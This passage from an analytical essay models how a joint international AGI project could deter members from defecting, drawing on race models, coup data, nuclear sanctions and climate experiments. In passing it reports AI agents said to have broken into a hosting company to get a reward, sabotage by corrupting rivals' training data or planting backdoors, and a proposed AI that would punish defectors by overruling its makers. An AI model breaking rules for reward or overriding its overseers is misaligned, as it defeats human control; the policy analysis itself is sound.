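At 20%, success is worth no more than staying, so even a member that was certain to win would gain nothing by leaving.

Published estimates of the danger cover this whole range. *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) cites Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk, who both put the chance of catastrophe at about 20%, and a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. These are opinions about AI in general, and a government working alone and in a hurry would probably run a higher risk. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the OpenAI agents that recently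 broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as evidence that AI systems will knowingly break rules to get a reward.

The joint project could also lose control of its AI. If it ran a 5% risk of doing so, staying would be worth 52 instead of 60. A punished defector would face the same risk, so failing would be worth −5 to it. The break-even odds would then be 57/75, or 0.76. Only the extra risk of going alone deters a member, so a careless project weakens this deterrent.

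A government might also not rank losing control so far below defeat. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) write in *Superintelligence Strategy* that before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. They fear that officials in an AI race would accept a risk above 10% rather than fall behind. A government that thinks ruin by its own AI is no worse than ruin by its former partners would value both at 0. Success would then be worth 85, and the break-even odds under the full penalty would be about 0.71.

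### The Manhattan trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to build superintelligence is self-defeating. It starts from two assumptions made by some advocates of racing, who want an American project modelled on the Manhattan Project. They assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this.

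An AI that could defeat every army would be the most dangerous system to lose control of, and it would be unusually hard to control. If AI improved gradually, rivals would notice the growing lead and could copy the advances or intervene, so a decisive advantage probably requires a very fast jump in ability. Control methods that worked on weaker systems may fail during such a jump, and there would be little time to find new ones.

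Katzke and Futerman also expect a controlled superintelligence to threaten the country that built it. The few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign states, which would make a coup much easier. This makes success less valuable to the public, but it could have the opposite effect for the leader who decides whether to defect, since that leader may be one of those few people.

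One analysis concludes that a race is a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back if the other does. In its example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. A state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability x can expect 10x from holding back and 2x + (1 − x) from racing, so holding back is better whenever x is above 1/9. Inspection would therefore not have to be perfect. But this low threshold depends on the invented payoff of 10. If mutual restraint were worth 3, a state would need to be at least 50% sure that its rival would hold back.

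For a joint project, Katzke and Futerman's argument amounts to the claim that V is below C, which would be true in the table if the risk of losing control were above 20%. They also describe a case where a state races anyway. The United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad as losing control, so it builds. Restraint makes sense only if the agreement brings the chance of China building one below 10%.

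Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that racing can make AI safer, because a country with a long lead can spend part of it on safety work. If he is right, a confident defector would consider its own risk of losing control quite low. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes China would not attack first and that Washington would use the time for safety, though they think the Trump administration has shown little interest in it. But they also weaken Katzke and Futerman's argument, because they expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and a government can't be deterred by a danger it doesn't believe in. The worst case for the partners is a government that believes superintelligence would give it a decisive advantage but doesn't believe it could lose control.

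They also disagree about how long inspection would work. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be easy to spot because it would need enormous data centres, though they admit that better algorithms could change this. Rendall and colleagues expect such algorithms to eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

### When the lead is only partly decisive

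A defection can also end in a partial success, which falls between a decisive advantage and failure. Suppose a member who defects has a 30% chance of a decisive advantage worth 100, a 30% chance of a partial success worth 70, and a 40% chance of a fully punished failure worth 0. Leaving is then worth 30 + 21 + 0 = 51, less than the 60 from staying. If every success were decisive, leaving would be worth 60 and the member would be indifferent.

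In this example, the possibility of partial success lowers the value of leaving because it replaces some decisive victories, but it would raise that value if it replaced failures. A member with a 30% chance of decisive advantage and a 70% chance of punished failure has an expected payoff of only 30, so it would be more tempted to leave if some of those failures became partial successes.

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of advantage that AI might provide. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its rivals in most conflicts, perhaps with a cyberweapon that disables their infrastructure, but their nuclear deterrent would still work. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could neutralise that deterrent too. A defector with only subnuclear dominance could probably deter a strike on its data centres, but it might still need foreign chips, markets and materials, and its partners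 could cut off its access to them.

The penalty partners can impose shrinks as the defector's lead grows. For example, suppose the defector's programme is worth 50 with no lead and 100 with a 12-month lead, and the penalty falls steadily from 50 to zero over that range.

| Defector's lead (months) | Worth before any penalty | Penalty the partners can still impose | Worth after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
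| 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 3 | 62.5 | 37.5 | 25 |
| 6 | 75 | 25 | 50 |
| 9 | 87.5 | 12.5 | 75 |
| 12 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

A member would leave if it expected a lead of more than 7.2 months, compared with 2.4 months without a penalty. Luck also matters less than when the defector needed a 12-month lead to escape punishment and got nothing for an 11-month lead. On this sliding scale, an even chance of no lead or a 12-month lead is worth 50, the same as a certain six-month lead.

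A defector that gains a decisive lead might still suffer losses. Delaney distinguishes a decisive advantage, which lets a state get its way against any rival, from an overwhelming one, which lets it do so while losing almost nothing. A state with only a decisive advantage would still lose trade by crushing its rivals, would divert resources from a fast-growing economy, and might risk its cities if some enemy warheads survived. It may therefore prefer a settlement, which would give its former partners some bargaining power. Unlike a threat of sanctions, this bargaining power doesn't require the partners to be able to punish the winner. They only have to be more useful to it as willing trading partners than as defeated rivals.

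### Sabotage before the bid is complete

Partners could also attack a defector's programme while it is running. Hendrycks and colleagues think great powers already deter each other in this way, a condition they call mutual assured AI malfunction. In their view, a state that tries to monopolise superintelligence threatens its rivals whether or not it keeps control of the technology, so they will disable the project before it finishes. The rivals might begin by spying, then use insiders or hackers to corrupt training data and weights. If that failed, they could openly attack cooling systems and power plants, and as a last resort bomb the data centres.

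Sabotage lowers a defector's chance of success. If it would stop half of the bids that would otherwise succeed, a member with a 90% chance is left with 45%, and a penalty of 50 for failure is then enough to deter it. Repairs and delays also hurt the defector even if it wins. If they reduce its payoff by 20 units whatever the outcome, the payoff from success (V) falls to 80 and the payoff from failure (F) falls to 30, so the break-even odds are 0.6 without any penalty for failure. At those odds, a certain loss of 20 deters as well as a loss of 50 that comes only if the bid fails, which happens 40% of the time.

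Sabotage of a defector's AI models might hurt it more if its bid succeeds than if it fails. Delaney suggests that attackers could plant hidden backdoors in a rival's models, or just claim to have done so, and the rival might then not trust its own AI for military use. Partners in a joint project would be well placed to make this claim, because they would have helped train the models the defector took.

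Hendrycks and colleagues argue that hardening a project against attack is impractical. Building data centres deep underground would take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars, and insiders could still sabotage them. Delaney thinks defence is more feasible because a state could spread its training over many sites, though he agrees that computing power is now concentrated and easy to damage.

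The main doubt is whether anyone would attack a nuclear power. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a war to stop a nuclear-armed state from doing something that looks harmless. They note that analysts disagree about whether cyberattacks alone would be enough. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States considered crippling the Chinese nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but it never attacked, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Rendall and colleagues still think a state might risk nuclear war if its rival's AI were clearly improving itself at explosive speed, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis.

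Katzke and Futerman take the danger of war more seriously. If the partners can spy on a project, they can copy its work and deny it a lead. If they cannot, they have more reason to attack. A project avoids both outcomes only if its rivals do not understand the stakes, it can hide its progress, or the rivals expect to win the race themselves. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which the runners-up regularly went to war with the leader, although players in a game do not face the destruction of a real war.

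A joint project that relied on sabotage for deterrence would have to stay easy to sabotage. Delaney notes that people who favour this kind of deterrence might advise against the highest level of computer security, so that rivals can watch and disrupt each other's work. That would also make the project's weights easier to steal. The kill switches in Forethought's design are a better compromise, because they let the founders stop the data centres without leaving them open to everyone else.

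### An AI that punishes treachery

Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, proposes a punishment that a defector could face even after gaining a decisive advantage. Governments, companies and the public would declare that breaking an agreement on AI is treachery, and that a defector should lose more than it gained. A future superintelligence would learn of this norm, probably from its training data. If it shared human values, it might punish the people who had cheated to create it, or refuse to reward them. A government considering defection would have to worry that its own AI would turn against it.

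To see how much worry is needed to deter a defector, suppose the AI might leave it with nothing even if its bid succeeds, as in a fully punished failure. If the defector puts the chance of this at 10%, success is worth 90, and it needs a 67% chance of success to break even under the full penalty. At 40%, success is worth 60, and no odds of success would tempt it to defect. Since the idea requires little more than a public declaration, even a small effect might be worthwhile.

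The proposal depends on whom the AI would obey. A government that defects wants a system that follows its orders, and many researchers define alignment this way. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, for example, call an AI aligned if it acts as its users or designers intend. Such a system could understand the norm perfectly and still help the defector. Manheim acknowledges this but thinks building such a system would be self-defeating, because nobody could trust a system that ignores commitments and widely held norms.

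That answer is weak on its most important point. An AI that ignores promises its owner made to others may still follow its owner's instructions, just as a loyal soldier may serve a treacherous government. Rendall and colleagues expect leaders to demand AI that serves their own interests. The defector could trust an obedient system even though no one else could, and that is roughly what the defector wants.

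The norm would have more force if the partners trained it into the project's models before anyone left. Delaney mentions a similar safeguard, written rules that would forbid an American AI to help overthrow foreign governments and require it to block the creation of any AI without the same rule. He doubts that the United States would accept such strict limits. A defector with the weights could try to train the norm out but might not be sure it had succeeded. It could also start again with its own model, but it would then lose much of the time it had saved by stealing the weights.

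A system that enforced such a norm would have to decide who defected first, and each government would present its own departure as a response to somebody else's cheating. If the system could overrule its makers on that question, they would have lost some control over it, and a mistaken verdict would be hard to appeal. Manheim claims only that the norm would shift incentives "at least marginally", which seems about right.

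### Why the fear of ruin may not hold states back

Tan, a finance researcher, argues that even a very high risk of catastrophe may fail to deter anyone. He models two states that are deciding when to deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost I and wins the prize, and its AI is safe with probability π. Otherwise both states suffer a catastrophe of size D. If the follower gets a share h of the prize, the payoffs are

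leader: (1 − h) × π × prize − (1 − π) × D − I

follower: h × π × prize − (1 − π) × D.

The term for the catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares leading with following. It is better to lead whenever

prize > I / [(1 − 2h)π],

however large D is. But deploying brings the leader an expected gain only if

prize > [I + (1 − π)D] / [(1 − h)π].

Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the suicide region, where both states race even though each expects to lose by it. With a cost of 10, an 80% chance of safety, a catastrophic loss of 400 and a winner-take-all prize, the states race for any prize above 12.5, but racing is worthwhile only for a prize above 112.5. Doubling the catastrophic loss to 800 raises the second threshold to 212.5 and does not change the first.

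An article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, compares AGI to a product with a 50% chance of exploding. Nobody would build it in a normal market, but rivals might if the winner gained control of the world and the explosion would hurt them all whether or not they built it. Nuclear deterrence works differently because a state that does not attack can expect to survive, so the damage from a war is a reason not to attack.

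D cancels out only if the rival will deploy when a state doesn't, and just as dangerously. Katzke and Futerman would dispute that assumption. If the rival would hold back, a state that waits avoids the catastrophe, and D matters again. For a member of a joint project, this depends on how likely another member is to leave and build the AI.

Call this chance g, and suppose the other member's success would leave everyone else with 0, or with −100 if it lost control, which again has a 15% chance of happening. A member that expects this should put a lower value on both staying and failing, since either would leave it exposed to this danger, while winning first would not.

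| Chance that another member builds the AI, g | Value of staying | Break-even odds, no penalty | Break-even odds, penalty of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 0.2 | 45 | 0.24 | 0.66 |
| 0.4 | 30 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| 1 | −15 | 0 | 0 |

The last row shows Tan's result: a member that is certain somebody else will build the AI gains by trying at any odds, whatever the penalty and however bad the catastrophe. At g = 0.26, the break-even odds under the full penalty are back at 0.6, the same as when the risk of losing control is left out. The shared harm from acceleration in RAND's game and the threshold for pausing in the model of Roussel and colleagues favour restraint for the same reason as the first row, because a state that holds back makes disaster less likely.

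A state's trust in its own safety work makes this worse. If it thinks it has an 80% chance of building a safe AI and its rival only 75%, building it first lowers the expected loss from catastrophe by 0.05 × 400 = 20 units, more than the cost of 10. It would deploy even if the prize were worthless. Tan calls this gain the saviour premium. The premium grows with D, so a frightening accident could speed up the race. In a joint project, a member that thought its partners careless might leave for safety's sake, and warnings about losing control would only make it more determined to leave.

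One of Tan's two proposals for changing the payoffs is to share the prize with the follower. If the follower got half, nobody would have a reason to go first. With the numbers above, the suicide region disappears only when the follower's share reaches about 47%. A joint project shares its prize by design, but a defector that had won could break any promise to share.

His other proposal is to make the leader bear a private loss, through escrow accounts or strict liability, if its AI causes a catastrophe. His formula for this loss must contain an error, because it gives zero when the winner takes everything. His thresholds imply a private loss as large as the shared one, which is 400 here, and nobody could collect it after a real catastrophe. Partners could adapt the idea by requiring every member to pay a deposit that it forfeits if it leaves. A deposit of 20 would deter as much as the 20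 units of damage from sabotage, with less risk of war, provided that the partners spent the money before a winner could demand it back.

Inspection can lower g directly. Tan finds that reliable monitoring removes the pressure to race while a rival is clearly far from AGI. But once monitoring shows that the rival is about to succeed, the side that is behind may rush out an unsafe system of its own.

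## Evidence from coups, bomb programmes and experiments on who takes such gambles

No government has defected from a joint AGI project, so evidence about who would try has to come from similar gambles. Coups match the penalty most closely, because plotters who succeed escape punishment. Nuclear weapons programmes match the gambler and the technology better, because a state has to work for years without knowing whether it will finish before somebody stops it. Laboratory games resemble defection less, but the experimenter controls what the players know.

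### The most hopeful member leaves first

Members of a project will judge their chances differently, and a defection happens as soon as one of them is hopeful enough. Suppose a project has five members whose chance of success is really 0.4, and each has to estimate it. Their estimates are independent and follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.15. With the illustrative payoffs and a penalty of 50, the break-even odds are 0.6, so the average member is a long way from leaving. Each member has a 9% chance of putting its odds above 0.6. The chance that at least one of the five does so is

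1 − 0.91⁵ ≈ 38%.

The more members there are, and the more they disagree, the worse this gets.

| Standard deviation of the estimates | One member | Five members | Nine members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2% | 11% | 19% |
| 0.15 | 9% | 38% | 58% |
| 0.20 | 16% | 58% | 79% |

In the middle row, a member that defects believes on average that its chance of success is 0.67. The true chance is 0.4, so leaving is worth 40 to it, while staying would have been worth 60. The threat was large enough to deter a member that knew its true chance, but too small to deter one with the defector's beliefs.

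Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe the same effect among people who all want what is best for everyone. Any of them can take a step that affects the whole group, such as publishing a dangerous discovery, and each takes it if she thinks it will do more good than harm. Their judgments are unbiased but contain random errors. If the step is harmful by one standard deviation of those errors, a single person would take it by mistake about 16% of the time, and at least one of four people would take it about half the time.

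Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated what the item is worth. A defector resembles the bidder more closely, because it wants the prize for itself. But an oil field at auction is worth about the same to every bidder, whereas members of a project may have different chances of success. If that is why their estimates differ, the most optimistic member may be right about its chances, and its partners would then face a strong defector.

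Either way, the partners have to base the threat on the highest estimate. To keep one member's chance of defecting to 5%, they need break-even odds of about 0.65 and a penalty of about 63. To keep the chance of any defection among five members to 5%, they need break-even odds of about 0.75 and a penalty of nearly 110, more than twice the 50 they can take.

Narrowing the disagreement does more. Reducing the standard deviation from 0.15 to 0.10 cuts the chance of a defection among five members from 38% to 11% without changing the penalty. Members that share research and use the same forecasts would also make similar errors. If their errors were identical, a defection would be no more likely with five members than with one, but if one wanted to leave, all five would.

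A sensible member could also correct for the curse on its own. Bostrom and colleagues recommend that each agent evaluate its estimate on the assumption that it is the most optimistic of the group. In one of their examples, an agent acting alone should go ahead whenever its estimate is above zero, but two agents should each wait for an estimate above 0.54, and four for an estimate above 1. In the illustrative project, the four members that stay estimate their chances at about 0.37 on average. A would-be defector that gave each of their estimates the same weight as its own 0.67 would arrive at 0.43, and stay.

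A government is unlikely to reason this way, because its partners have an interest in telling it that its chances are poor, and it may know things about its own laboratories that they don't. Bostrom and colleagues address their advice to agents acting for the common good, and even that advice has critics. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly favour conformity. A member that left because the project had become reckless might be the only one that was right.

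Defection out of fear is subject to the same selection effect as defection out of hope. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium could sustain a chain reaction, and at first he vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out he decided that Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off the British programme. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat, and he left the Manhattan Project. Other physicists may have seen the same possibility and kept quiet. Likewise, the first member to leave a project for fear that another will leave is likely to be the one with the most alarming view of its partners.

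Sanctions that need everyone's consent have the opposite problem, because the partner least willing to punish decides. As before, a partner punishes only if it estimates the defector's chance of success at below 0.2. Suppose the four remaining partners' estimates average 0.15 with a standard deviation of 0.05. Each partner then has an 84% chance of being willing to punish, but all four are willing only half the time. If three votes were enough, sanctions would go ahead 88% of the time.

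### How often coups succeed

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011), the standard source of data on coups, defines a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by soldiers or other members of the state's elite to unseat the chief executive. An attempt counts as a success if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. Of the 457 attempts in the data, 227 (49.7%) succeeded. The success rate was between 46% and 56% in every region except Europe, which had only 12 attempts.

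If the plotters had judged their chances correctly and acted only when they had better than a 60% chance of success, more than 60% of their attempts would have succeeded. Fewer did, so either the typical plotter was willing to act on odds of about even or worse, or plotters overestimated their chances. We cannot tell which from the success rate alone, because nobody recorded what the plotters believed. Both explanations are a problem for anyone relying on penalties for failure, because plotters either did not fear failure enough or underestimated its likelihood.

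JOP Blog's *The Morning After* notes that coup failures are often due partly to chance, such as bad weather or a poor network connection. A plotter can therefore judge the odds correctly and still lose.

The data also leave out everyone the penalty deterred, which is a bigger problem. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* counts 491 attempts since 1950 in more than 12,000 country-years, or about four per hundred. It argues that plotters act only when they have some assurance of success, because failure can bring prison, exile or death. The 50% is therefore the success rate for coups that somebody thought worth trying, and an officer picked at random would do much worse.

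Selection also makes the success rate a misleading guide to how well a penalty works. Suppose possible plotters' true chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each plotter knows his own. If the break-even odds are 0.2, then 80% of them try and 60% of the attempts succeed. A harsher penalty that raises the break-even odds to 0.6 cuts the share who try to 40%, but 80% of their attempts succeed. Someone who saw only the attempts might conclude that the harsher penalty had made coups easier.

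Harsher penalties may have deterred the more doubtful coup attempts after the Cold War. Attempts became much rarer than in the 1960s, and 12 of the 18 between 2003 and 2010 succeeded. But if each had an even chance, at least 12 would still succeed about one time in eight. More recently, Africa had 13 attempts from 2021 to 2023, eight of them successful, as Powell and Thyne told Index on Censorship. Weaker penalties alone would bring in more doubtful attempts and lower the success rate. When attempts multiply and most still succeed, the likelier explanation is that the plotters' odds have improved.

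Two features of the data matter for the comparison with AI. Powell and Thyne left out plots and rumours, partly because governments invent them to justify repression, so a plot that its authors abandoned counts as nothing. A secret AGI programme that a government quietly shut down would be missing in the same way. The seven-day rule also makes success easier than it is for a defector seeking a decisive advantage. General Abdourahamane Tiani took power in Niger in July 2023, which counts as a success, and in August 2026 he needed Russian forces to survive an attempted coup, according to Al Jazeera Centre for Studies' *Niger Coup*. (The database's website announced the same month that Powell and Thyne would soon revise the figures substantially.)

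### What happens to plotters who fail

Penalties for failed coups vary enormously. A military court in Sierra Leone sentenced 24 soldiers in 2024, some to as much as 120 years (ABC News, *24 Sierra Leonean soldiers are sentenced to long prison terms*). Brazil's Supreme Court gave former president Jair Bolsonaro 27 years and three months in September 2025. Yet most leaders of failed coups survive, and one recent estimate is that 40% of conspirators get off fairly lightly, according to Talking Points Memo's *The Difference Between the Coup Plotters Who Are Held to Account*, by political scientists who have catalogued coup attempts since 1945. Governments often demote plotters or exile them.

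If partners waived a penalty of 50 as often, the break-even odds would fall from 0.6 to 0.5. Some plotters later gain power despite a failed coup. Jerry Rawlings led a failed coup in Ghana in May 1979 and seized power there the next month. Hugo Chávez went to prison for a failed coup in 1992 and won Venezuela's presidential election in 1998.

Research on whether harsher punishment prevents coups is indirect. Easton and Siverson (2018), in *Leader survival and purges after a failed coup d’état*, start from the idea that a leader who survives a coup and purges his rivals severely will stay in power longer. The purge could lengthen his rule by deterring others or by removing people who might have led the next coup. Partners in a joint project can't eliminate a member state, so only the deterrent effect would carry over.

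Bove and Rivera's study of autocracies links purges to more coups and elected legislatures to fewer. They argue that sharing power with the elite reduces the danger of a coup and repressing the elite increases it, which fits the case for deterring defection by making membership more valuable. However, a dictator is most likely to purge his officers when he already suspects them, so some purges may be a response to a coming coup rather than a cause of it. Purges after failed coups also tend to be indiscriminate, according to JOP Blog. An officer who expects to be purged whether or not he plots has less reason to stay loyal, as does a member of an AGI project whose partners often accuse the innocent.

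A failed coup may deter the next one even if the punishment is mild. A War on the Rocks article on Russia's 2023 Wagner mutiny cites work by Joan Timoneda, Abel Escribà-Folch and John Chin, who argue that a failure shows would-be challengers how strong the ruler is. The failure would then deter them by lowering their estimate of p. A joint project could benefit in the same way if the first defector failed visibly. But the partners would have to publish what went wrong, which might teach the next defector how to avoid it.

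Coups also show how penalties on winners wear off. The African Union suspends countries after a coup and demands that the coup leaders not stand for election, but these leaders increasingly ignore the demand, ADF Magazine reports. Mamady Doumbouya took power in Guinea in 2021 and promised to hand over to civilians. By December 2025 he was running for president, DW's *How Africa can halt the 'new wave' of coups* (2025) reported.

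The comparison with coups is weakest after a failed attempt. Failed plotters are usually in custody or abroad, so they are easy to punish, and the political scientists in Talking Points Memo say this is why holding them to account should deter others. They think the same threat can backfire against a leader still in office by giving him a reason to cling to power. A government whose AGI bid has failed is still in office, with its army, its territory and perhaps nuclear weapons, so its partners will find it harder to punish than failed plotters.

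### Sanctions on nuclear programmes

Governments that seek nuclear weapons face a choice closer to that of a member of a joint project, because they also have an agreement to break. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most states have promised not to build the bomb and get help with civilian nuclear power in return.

In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, Nicholas Miller (2014) finds that sanctions have deterred states from starting bomb programmes since the late 1970s, when the United States made its threats credible by writing sanctions into law and imposing them regularly. Over the same period, they have failed to halt programmes already under way. States that fear sanctions don't start, so the states that end up being sanctioned are mostly those that sanctions can't hurt. Miller argues that sanctions have a poor reputation because people judge them by these cases, in which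 even the most heavily sanctioned countries have often carried on.

The bias can be large. Suppose ten states consider building a bomb, the threat of sanctions deters eight, and the other two start and continue despite sanctions. A study of only the imposed sanctions would find that they failed every time, while a study of all ten states would find that the threat worked in 80% of cases.

Miller has to infer which states were deterred from those that never started a bomb programme. Nearly a dozen countries began programmes between 1960 and 1980 and only a couple have since, according to *Nicholas Miller*, Brown University's profile of his work. He also finds that the more a country depended on the United States, the more likely it was to abstain. This matters for the inference because a general loss of interest in the bomb would not by itself explain why the dependent states held back most.

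Other things changed in those years too. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, and most of the states keenest on the bomb had already started their programmes. States that depend on the United States often have its protection, which reduces their need for a bomb, so the correlation could partly reflect the security guarantee. Reviewers in a roundtable on Miller's later book, published by the international security forum ISSF, nevertheless found his evidence on sanctions convincing.

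South Korea and Taiwan are partial exceptions. Both faced serious threats from their neighbours and had started bomb programmes, yet they stopped under American pressure. They relied on the United States for their defence, and stopping let them keep protection they would otherwise have lost. The contrast with countries that carried on fits the earlier analysis, in which a defector that has already begun turns back only if doing so leaves it better off.

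Miller's result is the best evidence that a threat of later penalties can stop states from starting a long and uncertain programme, but it probably overstates what the same threat would do in a joint AGI project. Sanctions fall on a state whether or not it succeeds in building a bomb, so they deter more than an equal penalty that falls only on a defector whose bid fails.

Kaplow (2022), in *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Security Institutions*, studied nuclear programmes from 1968 to 2010 and found that members of the nonproliferation regime were more likely to pursue weapons when violations had recently been more common. He argues that each state complies only as long as it believes the others do, and judges this mainly by their record. A common cause, such as a more dangerous world, could also explain the pattern. If his explanation is right, though, the first defection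 from a joint project weakens the remaining partners and also makes them trust each other less.

In an earlier paper, Kaplow and Robert Brown found that states that received help with the nuclear fuel cycle from the International Atomic Energy Agency were more likely to seek weapons. The help was a reward for good behaviour, but it also made a bomb cheaper to build. States that already wanted a bomb may have asked for more help, which would explain some of the link. A joint AGI project gives its members far more useful knowledge than the agency gave states.

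### North Korea, Iraq and Libya

North Korea, Iraq and Libya all joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and pursued the bomb in secret. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq turned to enriching uranium in secret. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, inspectors dismantled a programme much larger than foreign intelligence had realised. Libya bought designs and equipment from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan but built no weapon, and it gave the programme up in December 2003 in exchange for better relations with the West. North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions a few days later.

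It is tempting to conclude that North Korea judged its odds well and the other two judged them badly. But in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, the model by Bas and Coe, chance helps decide whether a programme finishes before its rival attacks. Suppose a programme has one step left, which it completes at a rate of 0.5 a year, and its rival discovers how far it has got at a rate of 1 a year and then stops it. The programme finishes first with probability

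0.5 / (0.5 + 1) = 1/3.

If three identical programmes each had a one-in-three chance of getting the bomb, on average one would succeed. These odds are invented, but they show why three outcomes are such weak evidence about the decisions behind them. If the partners in a joint AGI project saw a first defection fail, they should likewise be slow to conclude that defection doesn't work.

The three countries also differed in what they could lose. North Korea had been under American sanctions since the Korean War and traded little with the countries that threatened it. Suppose, on the illustrative scale, that keeping its promises is worth only 30 to an isolated state, a failed bid 20, and success still 100. Taking everything it has left is a penalty of 20, and its break-even odds are then

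p* = (30 − 20 + 20) / (100 − 20 + 20) = 0.3,

half those of a member with 60 to lose. Miller's finding about dependence points the same way. A project might therefore worry most about a member that gains little from it, even if that member is weak. North Korea had a protector in China as well, and enough artillery within range of Seoul to make an attack very costly, so its partners' threats were less believable than Iraq's enemies had made theirs. Scholars didn't foresee the outcome: according to the ISSF roundtable, Miller and Vipin Narang have written about why North Korea's success eluded most theories of international relations.

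Libya gave up its bomb programme in 2003 in exchange for the kind of return to normal relations that partners might offer a defector whose bid is going badly. Eight years later, rebels with NATO air support overthrew Muammar Gaddafi, and North Korea's government cited his fate as a reason to keep its weapons. A generous offer is less likely to persuade a failing defector if the last government to accept one did not survive, whatever the reason for its fall.

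It is uncertain how far this evidence applies to AI, partly because findings from one period hardly apply to another. When Kaplow built statistical models of proliferation from one period and tested them on others, he found that the causes had shifted since 1945. Another reason is that nuclear weapons need uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can count. Inspectors can also count chips, but not copies of a model's weights, so a secret AGI programme that began with stolen weights could have far less to hide than Iraq did.

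### Games with an uncertain danger threshold

None of the historical evidence shows what would have happened if the same governments had been more or less certain. Experiments can test the effect of uncertainty because the researcher controls it. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012), groups of ten students had to avoid a shared disaster.

Each player could buy up to 20 chips, ten of them at €0.10 each and ten at €1. Every player received €0.05 for each chip anyone bought. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15. Players could first make non-binding proposals and pledges.

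When everyone knows the threshold is 150 chips, the players only need to trust each other. If the other nine have bought 15 chips each, the tenth saves about €5 by buying only the cheap ones but loses €15 because the group misses the threshold. Barrett and Dannenberg found that groups in this position could usually cooperate. It made little difference if the size of the loss was uncertain, anywhere between €10 and €20.

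In another version, the threshold was equally likely to be any value from 100 to 200. Each extra chip in that range lowered the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which was worth €0.15 to the buyer. With the €0.05 return, a chip that cost €1 was worth €0.20 to its buyer and €2 to the group. This made the game a prisoner's dilemma again, and cooperation collapsed. Groups agreed on collective goals but did not buy enough chips to meet them.

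How wide does the range have to be for this to happen? If it is w chips wide, a player gains by buying an expensive chip only if

15/w + 0.05 > 1,

which means that w must be below about 16. In a follow-up in 2014, Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width and found that behaviour changed sharply on either side of such a line. Groups often avoided the disaster when the range was narrow and almost never did when it was wide. Reducing the uncertainty a little, without crossing the line, did not help much.

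For AI, the threshold would be the level of capability at which developers lose control. Suppose a defector with a 70% chance of success faces the full penalty, so that leaving is worth 70 and staying 60. On some scale of danger, its private programme would push capabilities five points beyond what the project would reach, and a loss of control would lower its payoff by 100. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in the next 100 points, the extra risk is 5%, which reduces the value of leaving to 65, so it still leaves. If it knew the threshold lay somewhere in the next 20 points, the extra risk would be 25%, which would reduce the value of leaving to 45, so it would stay.

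Forecasters disagree so much about when AI becomes dangerous that a real government wouldn't know where the danger begins. The experiments therefore suggest that evidence about where it begins might keep members in the project, but warnings about how bad a disaster would be won't. Participants in Fernández Domingos and Han's laboratory race also hardly reacted when the maximum chance of a setback rose.

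This can be reconciled with the race models in which technological uncertainty makes states more careful, because the uncertainty is of a different kind. A state gains less from cutting corners when it doesn't know whether extra speed will win the race, but it gains less from being careful when it doesn't know where the danger lies. A joint AGI project would face both kinds of uncertainty, and which had more effect would depend on whether its members think more about beating each other or about losing control.

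The games leave out most of what partners in a joint AGI project would rely on. No player could leave with the group's knowledge, punish another player, or win a prize large enough to escape the disaster. The players were students who had a few euros at stake, decided within an hour or so, and had no voters or generals to answer to. Unlike the coup and nuclear records, though, the games kept cautious players in the data, because Barrett and Dannenberg chose which uncertainty each group faced. Nobody seems to have run a similar experiment on defection, in which some players may leave a group for a chance at a win that the others could not punish, and the experimenter varies the size and certainty of the penalty for failing.
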